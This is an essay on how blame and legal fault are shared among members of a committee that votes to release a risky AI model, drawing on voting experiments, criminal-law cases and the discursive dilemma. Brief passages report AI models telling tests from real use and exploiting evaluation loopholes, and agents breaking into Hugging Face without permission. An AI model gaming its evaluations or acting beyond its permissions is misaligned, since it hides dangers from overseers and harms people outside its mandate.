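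The view that everyone is fully responsible has its own difficulty with the difference between a 4–3 vote and a 6–1 vote. Its defenders can say that the six who approved in one case and the four in the other made the same choice on the same evidence, and that the count was a matter of luck. This is persuasive if nobody knew how the others would vote, but less so if a member voted last, with the count at 3–3, knowing that their vote would decide the release. That member does seem worse than one who added a sixth approval, though perhaps because of what the last voter knew rather than because of the count.

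Some of the disagreement goes away once people specify whether they want to divide compensation or blame. Compensation has a fixed total, because the injured should be paid once for each loss, so if several people pay, somebody has to set their shares. Felsenthal and Machover accept that relative shares may be needed for this. Blame has no fixed total, so six people can each deserve serious blame for the same release, or only mild blame if the mistake was an easy one to make. A's 1/3 is therefore better evidence of how much A could have done about the release than of how much A's blame should be reduced.

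### How do people judge committee votes?

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested whether ordinary people's judgements follow the formula. They recruited 208 people in the United States through an online marketplace and showed them imaginary political committees of three or five members. They varied the members' parties, which party supported the policy, how many votes the policy needed and how each member voted. They excluded situations in which most members voted against what their parties would suggest, which left 170.

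Each participant saw 17 situations and used a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") to rate how responsible a member was for the policy's passing or failing. In some situations, participants rated two members from different parties, so there were 250 average ratings to explain. Participants rated only members whose votes matched the outcome, so the experiment has no data on dissenters like G.

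Ratings rose as a member came closer to being pivotal, but by much less than the formula predicts. In a committee of five that needs three votes, the formula gives a supporter a degree of responsibility of 1/3 after a 5–0 vote and 1 after a 3–2 vote. In the statistical model that Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted to the ratings, that change alone adds only about 10 points out of 100. People evidently did not think that a supporter in a unanimous vote was only a third as responsible as one in a 3–2 vote.

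The number of colleagues who voted the same way as a member had at least as strong an influence. The more there were, the lower participants rated the member, even when the member was equally close to being pivotal. In the same comparison, this adds about another 11 points to the rating of the member in the 3–2 majority. When a policy failed, participants held its opponents from the party that supported it slightly more responsible than its opponents from the other party. Party made no clear difference when a policy passed.

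The researchers also considered how much a policy's chances seemed to depend on a member before anyone voted. They introduced this factor because of earlier experiments on teams. When two teammates both failed, people held each more responsible if the team had needed both to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The pivotal-vote formula predicts the reverse, since in the second case either teammate's success would have changed the result. In the voting experiment, this factor had a modest effect once the model included the other factors. The full model accounted for 62% of the variation in the average ratings.

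Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues separated two of these influences in four later experiments, reported in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). They asked people how important a committee member's vote had been and how surprising it was, and the answers predicted other people's judgements of responsibility. Importance mattered more when participants judged how responsible a member was, while surprise mattered more when they judged how wrongly the member had acted. So even in ordinary use, people distinguish how responsible someone is from how wrongly they acted.

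These experiments help predict how the public or a jury might react. Someone who broke with the usual pattern to cast a deciding vote for a harmful model could expect harsher treatment than the sixth person to vote for it. The ratings are weaker evidence of what either person deserves, because participants in the 2015 experiments learned the members' parties and votes, but not what the members had read or whether the policy had hurt anyone.

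Baron and colleagues point out that people who choose the middle of the scale in studies of causation also tend to report low confidence. A responsibility rating of 50 may therefore mean "I'm not sure" rather than "half responsible".

The finding about conformity is the best reason not to treat the participants' ratings as a measure of what each member deserves. Participants were more lenient towards members who voted like everyone else. If six people each approve a model because they see the others doing so, all six would receive that leniency, even though their conformity made the committee a poor check on the release.

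## What must a member have known or foreseen to be at fault?

Whether a member of the release committee is at fault for contributing to a harm depends on what they knew or should have found out before voting, and on whether the risk was worth taking.

The six members who approved the release had a report that called the safeguards "probably adequate". Anyone who read it learned that the safeguards might fail, but that the staff did not expect them to. Both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would therefore cite the report.

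### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. People act purposely if they want a result and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. English law uses the term "intention" rather than "purpose", and a jury may find intention when someone foresaw a result as virtually certain.

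If a member believed the report, they neither wanted the harm nor thought it practically certain. So purpose and knowledge would matter only for an unusual member, such as one who had learned privately that attackers could already get past the safeguards.

Recklessness is a more serious possibility for members who read the report. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions. It held that people are reckless about a result only if they are aware of the risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know about, to take it. Unlike the boys, the members who read "probably adequate" were aware of a risk, so the argument would be about whether taking it was reasonable.

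A member who never opened the report may not have known of the risk, and so may escape a charge of recklessness that a colleague who read it would face. In a civil claim, negligence usually covers such a member, because the court asks what a reasonable person in that position would have done. Criminal law is less reliable here. Honey Rose, an English optometrist, failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a condition that killed him five months later. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, holding that a serious and obvious risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination.

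The member who did not read the report could try the same argument, but it would be weaker than Rose's. She was carrying out a routine eye test, while the committee had met to decide whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A member would know from that subject alone that lives could be at stake.

In Germany, as in the leather-spray case, a member who sees the risk and accepts it acts intentionally, while one who sees it but trusts that no harm will result is only negligent. Both may have read the same sentence about the risk and voted the same way, so a court would have to infer each member's attitude to the risk from what they said and did.

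### What should a member do when tests cannot rule out danger?

"Probably" can mean a wide range of probabilities. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, proposed in 1964 that "probable" should mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. If the staff meant that, they saw roughly one chance in four that the safeguards were inadequate. The chance of harm would be lower, since someone would also have to attack the safeguards and then make something dangerous. A member who took "probably" to mean 95% thought they were approving a much smaller risk than one who took it to mean 60%. Asking the staff for a number, or at least for the reason they could not give one, would have taken a minute.

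Saying that tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the model did alarmingly well, or that the tests were too weak to show whether it has the ability. More testing might help if the tests were too weak, but alarming results call for stronger safeguards or narrower access.

Releasing a model after such a finding is not careless in itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025, with added safeguards, although tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A member could therefore argue that the committee followed industry practice. Courts consider that argument but do not have to accept it. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to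 receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the American court still held these owners liable because a whole trade can lag behind what care requires.

Reassuring test results also deserve less trust than they once did. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that a model has such an ability, and their test would detect it 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. But if the test would detect the ability only half the time, because the model can often tell that it is being tested, the chance falls only to about 11%. A member who knows only that the model passed cannot tell which figure applies.

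What a reasonable member should foresee depends on the date of the vote. By September 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the US Senate was investigating OpenAI (International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, but that none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026). A member who approves a model now can't plausibly say, as one could have in 2023, that nobody expected models to act without permission.

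There is no agreed standard for a good enough test. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, and testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). The lack of a standard makes it harder to show that a particular member fell short, but it also gives members a reason to leave a wider margin for error, as an engineer does with an unfamiliar material.

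### When may a member rely on the staff?

Members of a release body cannot rerun the tests, so they have to be able to rely on other people's work. German company law offers a workable standard for when they may do so. In a 2011 civil case about the internet company ISION, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that directors may rely on a legal opinion if the adviser is qualified and independent, they have given the adviser all the relevant facts, and they check whether the answer is plausible. The court later explained that "independent" means free from instructions about the result, so an employee can qualify.

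The staff at an AI company will usually be qualified, but it is harder to judge whether they are free from pressure about the result when the launch date is already set. The plausibility check means noticing, for example, that the summary is worded more confidently than the results justify, or that the testers asked for two weeks with the model and got two days. A member does not need to know any microbiology to do this.

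Experts can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they cannot settle whether it is "probably adequate." That also depends on how much risk the company may impose on other people, which the committee exists to decide. In the leather-spray case, the laboratory chief told the directors that the tests showed no toxicity and therefore gave no reason for a recall. The directors could reasonably believe him about the tests, but they still had to decide whether to go on selling a product that was putting people in hospital.

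Deference becomes wilful blindness when a member avoids the truth on purpose. The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which it borrowed the idea from criminal law. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoid confirming it, and that the law may then treat them as if they knew.

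On this definition, the member who left the report unopened out of laziness is not wilfully blind. A member who suspects that the full results are bad and asks the staff for only the summary may well be wilfully blind. The same is true of an executive who has outside experts test a version of the model with strong safeguards, then cites their findings to support releasing a version with weaker ones.

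### Who is at fault if the report was incomplete?

If the model failed a test and staff hid the result by leaving it out of their report, the staff are at fault, but a member who had no reason to suspect them is not. If staff didn't have time to run the test, whoever set the deadline may be at fault. If the report's contents page showed that nobody had tested for something obvious, the members share the fault because they could see the gap.

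Disputed accounts of OpenAI's early safety reviews show how much can depend on what a member knew. A joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, approved new models and features. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. By that account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. TBPN Digest (2025) adds that she learned this by asking for the documentation. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, as Windows Central also reported from the *Journal*, and a director heard about it from an employee. All three summaries go back to Hagey's reporting, which relied on insiders, so they do not corroborate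 one another.

Toner has made a broader accusation in her own name. Marcus quotes her in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* as saying that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked. In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw video testimony in which she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the same jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

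OpenAI's present leadership also disputes Toner's version of events. Windows Central reported that its chair, Bret Taylor, said a review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over product safety or security. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, cited the review again in an article for *The Economist*, and Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* identifies the law firm behind it as WilmerHale. But the review's finding concerns the reasons for the dismissal, and Altman's denial was general, so neither settles whether he told the directors about three approvals or, if he did, whether he was mistaken or meant to mislead them.

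A separate dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that she had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and that his account differed from Altman's. Musk's lawyer went further, contending that OpenAI released the model without a safety review. An expert on Musk's side testified that no board could accept such conduct if this was true, Piedmont Exedra reported.

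Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had included Murati's screenshots about the episode in a memo to the independent directors. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows that he never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". Murati's evidence about what Altman told her is first-hand, but Sutskever's memo only repeats it and so does not corroborate it.

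If Hagey's account is right, the directors were not at fault for believing at first that the joint board had approved all three features, because a board can normally take its CEO's word about what another committee decided. That would change once Toner had seen the documents. A director who then accepted the CEO's next such assurance without asking for proof would be relying on someone whose last one had been wrong. TBPN Digest describes Toner and another director as frustrated that they lacked the depth to evaluate the models' risks, but some of the most useful checks, such as counting how many features had been approved, need no technical skill.

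### Does the attacker's crime excuse the committee?

In the example, somebody got past the safeguards and used the model to hurt people. Courts often treat another adult's free and deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man had freely chosen to inject the drug. The committee could argue that the attacker's choice was even freer, since nobody provided the model for hurting people.

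The argument is much weaker when the precaution was meant to prevent that very act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The court held the decorator liable for the loss because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Similarly, under American tort law, a crime does not relieve a negligent person of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct negligent.

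Both of those rules concern compensation, but German criminal courts have reasoned similarly. In 2009 a teenager killed 15 people in and around the town of Winnenden with a pistol that his father had left unlocked in a bedroom. In 2013 a court in Stuttgart convicted the father of negligent homicide, although the son had fired every shot deliberately. An English court that followed *Kennedy* might well decide otherwise.

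A safeguard against biological misuse resembles a lock on a gun cabinet. The members had read a report on that kind of misuse, so they cannot claim the attack was a surprise. They would have a better defence if the attacker had done something outside the risks they had to consider, such as using the model to plan a kidnapping. A court is also more likely to blame the committee if a well-known trick defeated the safeguards than if the attacker spent months getting past them and bribed an employee.

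When a model does harm without a malicious user, as when agents broke into Hugging Face, no criminal act comes between the release and the injury. The model cannot take the criminal's place either. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, because a system cannot choose not to act as it does. So causation is simpler in these cases, but foresight may be harder to prove. A committee that has a report on terrorists knows what to worry about, but a model acting on its own may do something that nobody thought to test. Members are easier to fault if someone warned them, as some testers did before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

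### "A rival would have released it anyway"

The excuse that a rival would have supplied a similar model anyway fails as an argument about causation, because the rival did not in fact supply the model that hurt people. The officer's claim that the CEO would have found someone more willing fails for the same reason. The excuse is stronger as an argument about fault. If an equally dangerous model is already available to everyone, releasing another may add little risk, and a member who knows this is taking a smaller risk. The marginal-risk clauses in company policies are based on this idea.

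How much risk a second model adds depends on the safeguards. Suppose an attacker will try every model available, and each model's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. With one model on the market, the attacker has a 10% chance of success. With two, the chance is 19%, so the second release nearly doubles the risk. If the rival's model has no safeguards at all, the attacker can use that one, and the second release adds no risk. The excuse therefore works best for a member who can show that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and it hardly works if the rival was just as careful.

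Members more often have to predict that someone else will release a similar model than point to one already released. History partly supports such predictions. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes how other people, including an undergraduate, worked to reproduce it until somebody succeeded. Holding back therefore depended on cooperation from others in the field. But GPT-3, its much larger successor, had what Shevlane calls a "compute moat", because few others could afford the computing power to copy it. OpenAI also kept that model on its own servers and controlled who could use it.

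Rivals do not always go ahead, either. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). A member who assumes that a rival will release a dangerous model may be wrong, and the rival's decision-makers may be assuming the same about the member's company. Even a correct prediction is relevant only to harm done after the rival's release. If the rival was six months behind, an attacker who struck in the second month could not have used its model.

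### "The benefits justified the risk"

Whether a risk was justified is part of the definition of fault rather than an excuse. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless or negligent only if the risk they take is unjustifiable, and under *R v G* the risk must be unreasonable. Surgeons risk patients' lives every day without being reckless, because the operation is worth the risk. A model that speeds up medical research might save more people than it endangers, and a member who weighed this honestly and got it slightly wrong is not obviously to blame.

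A member has to compare release with the other available options, though, not only with never releasing the model. Suppose the model would save 300 lives in its first year through better medicine, and releasing it now would cause 100 deaths on average through misuse. Releasing it now looks better than never releasing it. But suppose two more months of work on the safeguards would cut the expected deaths from 100 to 20. The delay would lose two months of benefits, or 50 lives, but prevent 80 deaths. A member who compared release only with permanent refusal would approve the model, and 30 more people would be expected to die than if the committee had waited. The committee nearly always has an option like this, such as a delay or access for a smaller group of users.

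It also matters who benefits. A surgeon's patient agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it, while the people a released pathogen would kill have agreed to nothing and may never have used the model. A court would probably give the company's revenue little weight against other people's lives, as the BGH did with the spray maker's sales. Under the Model Penal Code, a court also judges a risk by the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about, so members cannot rely on benefits discovered only afterwards.

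For the worst harms, some company leaders have publicly rejected this kind of weighing. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, that would forbid releasing any model with a catastrophic risk above zero, but OpenAI's own framework allows the CEO to accept the risk that remains. A court would be unlikely to hold members to the literal standard, though an OpenAI executive would find it awkward to argue after a catastrophe that the risk had been worth taking.

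## Can a committee be at fault when none of its members is?

A committee can approve a model that every one of its members considers unsafe, even if they all read the report carefully and vote honestly. Suppose a company releases a model only if the model has adequate safeguards against biological misuse, cyber misuse and misalignment (the model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). A committee of three, X, Y and Z, decides on each safeguard separately by majority vote.

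| Member | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Misalignment | Fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Inadequate | Adequate | Adequate | No |
| Y | Adequate | Inadequate | Adequate | No |
| Z | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate | No |
| Majority | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | No, but nobody asked |

Each safeguard passes 2–1, so the company releases the model. Yet each member thinks a different safeguard is inadequate, and under the company's rule one inadequate safeguard is enough to stop a release. If the members had voted directly on whether to release the model, they would have rejected it 3–0.

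### The discursive dilemma

A group's majority views on several questions can contradict its majority view on the conclusion that follows from them, a conflict philosophers call the discursive dilemma. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, illustrates it with a court example that goes back to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant did something, whether a contract prohibited it and whether the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different question, so each would find for the defendant, but a majority answers yes to every question, which implies liability. A group that wants consistent views therefore cannot always follow its majority on every question.

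X, Y and Z have to give up either the majority view that each safeguard is adequate or the unanimous view that the model is unsafe. *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) reports that Kornhauser and Sager thought voting on the separate questions suits a group trying to find the truth, while voting on the conclusion suits one combining preferences. A release committee does both, since it has to judge how well a safeguard works and how much risk is acceptable.

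The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each member judges each safeguard correctly 80% of the time, and all these judgements are independent. If all three safeguards are adequate, the committee releases the model 72% of the time with separate votes and 52% with a direct vote. If exactly one is inadequate, it releases the model 8.3% of the time with separate votes and 4.5% with a direct vote. With a direct vote, the committee therefore releases about half as many dangerous models but holds back many more safe ones. It never releases a model that separate votes would have stopped, because the two members needed to approve the model must both accept every safeguard, so each safeguard would also pass a separate vote.

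Courts can partly avoid the choice, but a company has to either release the model or not. As Rich and Knowlton point out, judges in many countries publish separate reasons, so their views on each question are recorded alongside the result.

### Could X have stopped it?

Each safeguard passed with exactly the two votes it needed, so no member who voted to accept one can defend themselves by saying that their vote made no difference. X could have stopped the release by rejecting the cyber safeguards, and Y and Z could each have stopped it too.

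X can instead say that the cyber safeguards were fine. Suppose someone later uses the model in a biological attack. X voted against the biological safeguards and was right. Y and Z accepted them, but perhaps on evidence that would have convinced most careful people. If so, X made no mistake, Y and Z made a reasonable one, and it is hard to find anyone at fault. Still, something has clearly gone wrong when a committee approves a model that none of its members believes is safe.

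If the committee or the company did wrong but no member is responsible, there is a responsibility void. The philosopher Philip Pettit used a similar case to argue that such voids exist, and that groups should therefore be held responsible for what they do.

### Can the company be to blame in its own right?

List, building on his work with Pettit, argues that some organised groups are agents. He defines an agent as something that has a picture of how things are, has goals, and acts on the two together. Companies seem to qualify. Economists explain what firms do by citing the firms' aims and beliefs about the market. List thinks that if economists cannot do without such explanations, we should at least presume that the aims and beliefs are real.

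A responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and be guided by that judgement, have access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. A dog, for example, is an agent but not a responsible one. List sees no reason why a company with the right procedures could not meet these conditions. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, argues more briefly that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable, roughly meaning that others can reason with them.

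The sinking of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people, shows why the question matters. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety at every level, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The argument for holding the company responsible has to rest on what it was able to know and do. List does not argue that the company must be responsible because somebody has to be. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures people in a town centre, there may be nobody to blame, and the crowd is not an agent.

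By this standard, the company that employs X, Y and Z is a better candidate for blame than their committee. The committee could answer three questions, but it had no way to act on its members' shared belief that the model was unsafe. The company wrote the rule, controlled the model, and could have asked the members whether they thought the model was safe.

One objection to blaming the company is that it lets everyone inside avoid blame, which was part of Thompson's complaint about blaming only organisations. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that any useful purpose served by holding corporations morally responsible could be achieved without doing so. Pettit worries instead that if groups were exempt from responsibility, people could use them to do things for which nobody would have to answer.

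List answers the objection by saying that the group's responsibility is additional to any its members bear. Individuals can be responsible for carrying out a group's decision, for authorising it, or for designing the organisation that made it. In the example, these might be the executive who launched the model, the directors who approved the release policy, and whoever wrote a procedure under which members never give an overall view. The designer may be the easiest to fault, because scholars had known about the problem for decades and testing a few possible votes on paper would have revealed it.

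This reply does not guarantee that the individuals' blame adds up to the group's. The designer might have left years ago, or might have had good reason to choose separate votes, since they reject fewer safe models. List accepts that the individuals' responsibility may fall short of the group's. His view allows for a void but does not show that there is one in the case of X, Y and Z.

### Was voting honestly the only option?

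Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, objected that philosophers had been "too quick" to conclude that no individual is responsible in such cases. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they were capable of acting responsibly, their conduct was a cause of it under the NESS test, and they had a reasonable alternative less likely to contribute to it. X had such an alternative, which was to reject all three safeguards.

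That would have meant saying that the cyber safeguards were inadequate while believing they were adequate. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, say that Pettit's void appears only if such strategic voting is not allowed. They call this a normative void because a moral rule against insincere votes creates it, and they think committee members may reasonably vote strategically.

This answer is uncomfortable for a release committee. If X records a failure that X does not believe in, engineers may spend weeks repairing a safeguard that works, and the next committee will read a false record. But X also had honest options, such as telling the others, "I accept two of these safeguards, but I don't think we should release this model," and asking whether they agreed. All three would have quickly found that they did. The void remains only if the procedure prevented that conversation or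 X had no reason to think it was needed.

Braham and van Hees also describe an epistemic void, in which everyone has a justified but false belief about the situation. Suppose each member had excellent grounds to be certain that the other two would reject the cyber safeguards. Each could then accept them, believing that one vote could not help get the model approved. Braham and van Hees consider such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees. Voids arise more easily when people cannot confer, as when two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and each sensibly goes to a different one.

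### Which procedures leave nobody responsible?

Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, worked out when a responsibility void can arise in any procedure of this kind, where members vote on separate criteria and the results determine the decision. They assume that members know the rules but not how the others will vote, that they may vote insincerely, and that no member can pass or block a criterion alone. A member counts as responsible for a decision if they could have done more to avoid it, meaning that some other vote would have prevented it in every case where their actual vote would have, and in at least one other case.

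X could have done more, because rejecting all three safeguards always does at least as much to stop a release as rejecting one. The same goes for Y and Z, so there is no void. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that there is no void whenever each criterion always counts in the same direction, as when a better safeguard can only help the case for releasing a model. They also prove that if a majority decides each criterion and voids are impossible, at least a majority of the members is responsible for the decision.

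Voids can arise even in an ordinary procedure with three outcomes, when the same answer sometimes favours a decision and sometimes counts against it. Suppose the company releases a model to everyone if all three safeguards pass, to nobody if none passes, and otherwise only to a few trusted customers. The committee passes two safeguards, and one of the trusted customers uses the model to hurt people. No member had a vote that was sure to be at least as good as any alternative at avoiding limited access. Accepting a safeguard might have turned limited access into full release, or it might have turned no release into limited access. By this definition, nobody is responsible for limited access.

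That void disappears if we ask why anyone got the model, instead of why the committee chose this level of access over another. Rejecting every safeguard was the best way to keep the model from being available to anyone, so members who accepted one are responsible for its being available. The people it injured would surely ask about that, and would care less about the choice between levels of access.

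Under this broad definition, X could have avoided responsibility only by voting against two safeguards that X believed were adequate. Duijf and Van De Putte accept this, since their definition gives no special weight to what members believe. So they have shown that X had a way of resisting the release, but not that X was at fault for not using it. Under the same definition, a member who rejected all three safeguards without opening the report would not be responsible for the release, even though they had neglected their job.

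### What if responsibility requires a guarantee?

A stricter standard produces many more voids. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold a person responsible only if, at some point, they could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. When three people vote simultaneously, none of them can guarantee a different outcome, because the other two may outvote them, so this standard holds none of X, Y and Z responsible.

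Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure avoids responsibility gaps only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one person can impose either outcome. They illustrate this with a dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee of three. If the committee decides by majority, the dean is always responsible and the committee members never are. OpenAI's CEO, who can decide with or without the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, is in much the same position as the dean. At Anthropic, assuming the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release, either can block it, so both are responsible for a release that goes ahead.

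This standard seems too strict for votes. It would clear all four members of a 4–3 majority who voted simultaneously, though each of their votes was pivotal. It also makes responsibility depend on when members vote. If X, Y and Z vote aloud in that order, X still cannot guarantee anything. But once X has rejected the biological safeguards, Y can stop the release by rejecting them too, and so can Z if Y does not. Y and Z are therefore responsible, but X is not. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, find a similar effect with three factories that each dump waste into one of two lakes. If they choose at the same time, none can guarantee that the fish survive, but if they choose in turn, the last one sometimes can.

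### A void, missing evidence or a small share?

In a true responsibility gap, every member behaved reasonably, so even a complete recording of the meeting would show no one at fault. People often use the term for cases where they simply cannot find out who was responsible. If a member ignored a warning and the minutes do not mention it, that member is still at fault, and a recording would show it.

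After the 6–1 vote, each of the six bears some responsibility, even if only a small part, so there is no responsibility void here either. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use "diffusion" for cases where sharing responsibility obscures what each person must answer for. They show that two people can avoid diffusion only if one of them decides alone.

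Members can also be responsible for different parts of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. Suppose a committee splits evenly between full release, limited release and no release, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of full release. A member who voted for limited release helped to get the model released and could have voted against any release. That member is responsible for the release, but not for the lack of limits on who can use the model. Braham and van Hees prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes and no single person can impose any of them, a procedure must allow either responsibility voids or fragmentation. They would accept fragmentation, because they think a void lets culpable managers escape responsibility.

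*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem as a gap between collective and individual responsibility, in which a group is responsible for something and none of its members is. This is narrower than Thompson's difficulty in identifying who is responsible, which can arise even when somebody is. The book also separates blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as obligations, so a group can have a gap in one and not in another. For example, each of the three members might have fulfilled every duty they had, while nobody had the duty to ask whether the model as a whole was safe.

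A committee can also miss a danger because each member knows only part of it. Suppose one reviewer knows that a filter fails on very long documents, and another knows that the new model accepts documents ten times as long as the old one did. Neither fact is alarming alone, and each reviewer reports only on their own subject. No one person then has all the information needed to see the danger, even though the company does. If someone had the job of comparing the two reports, that person may be at fault. If nobody did, whoever divided up the work is to blame, provided they should have seen the risk of dividing it that way.

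### How often would this happen?

The exact pattern in the table is rare if the members' judgements are independent and all three are equally likely to accept a given safeguard. If each member accepts each safeguard 80% of the time, the pattern occurs in about 1.3% of votes, and no other acceptance rate raises that above 2%. A milder conflict is much more common. In about one in five votes at the same 80% rate, the committee releases a model that at least two of its three members consider unsafe. In most of those cases, the third member accepted every safeguard and supported the release, and so can be asked to defend it.

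The full pattern could be more likely on a committee of specialists. Suppose X works on biology, Y on cybersecurity and Z on alignment, and each rejects the safeguards in their own field half the time but accepts those in each other field 95% of the time. The pattern would then appear in about 9% of votes. But in those votes Y and Z would have outvoted a biologist on biology. If they knew of X's objection and could not say why it was wrong, they are at fault for overruling it, so there is no void.

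A true void is therefore unlikely. It requires that the members had no reasonable chance to learn that they all opposed the release, and that the people who designed the procedure had no reason to expect the problem. Where a CEO makes the final decision, the CEO must also have acted reasonably in accepting the risk. A case of scattered knowledge could occasionally meet these conditions, particularly with a new kind of danger that nobody had thought to assign to anyone. A vote like the one in the table hardly ever could, because anyone who looked at the results before the launch would see that three people each thought the model was unsafe.

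## What must a member do after being outvoted, or after harm appears?

G, who cast the only vote against the release, did not help cause it under any of the main tests of causation. But G still works at the company, still believes that the safeguards are inadequate, and may know things that the board and the public do not. If reports of injuries arrive a month later, all seven members must decide how to respond. G's earlier vote against the release does not count as a proposal to withdraw the model.

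### Is a vote against the release enough?

An outvoted member usually has to accept the result. A committee could not work if everyone who lost a vote kept fighting it, and the outvoted member may be wrong. Suppose G loses a 6–1 vote on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. If the safeguards were as likely to be adequate as not before the vote, and each member independently judges correctly 70% of the time, the six are about 69 times as likely to be right as G. But if the six all relied on one report that is right 70% of the time, their votes count as a single opinion, and G is as likely to be right as they are. G should therefore find out what the others relied on before taking the matter further.

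G has a much stronger reason to go on if the others lacked some facts. If they never saw a test result that G has seen, or if someone misled them about it, they have not really considered and rejected G's objection.

A dissenter can also become a contributor later. If G votes against release but then writes the announcement that calls the model safe, the earlier vote does not excuse this new act.

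The effect of abstaining depends on the voting rules. G's committee needs four approvals, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. It would be different if a proposal needed only a majority of the votes cast. If three members approved, two objected and two abstained, the proposal would pass, but a vote against from either abstainer would have tied the vote at 3–3 and defeated it. Each abstention would therefore be decisive, and neither abstainer could honestly claim to have had no part in the approval.

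### An objection that never reached the top

An adviser has no vote, so an objection helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the release. The engineers who tried to delay the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 spoke up clearly and in time, but the officials who made the final decision never heard their objections.

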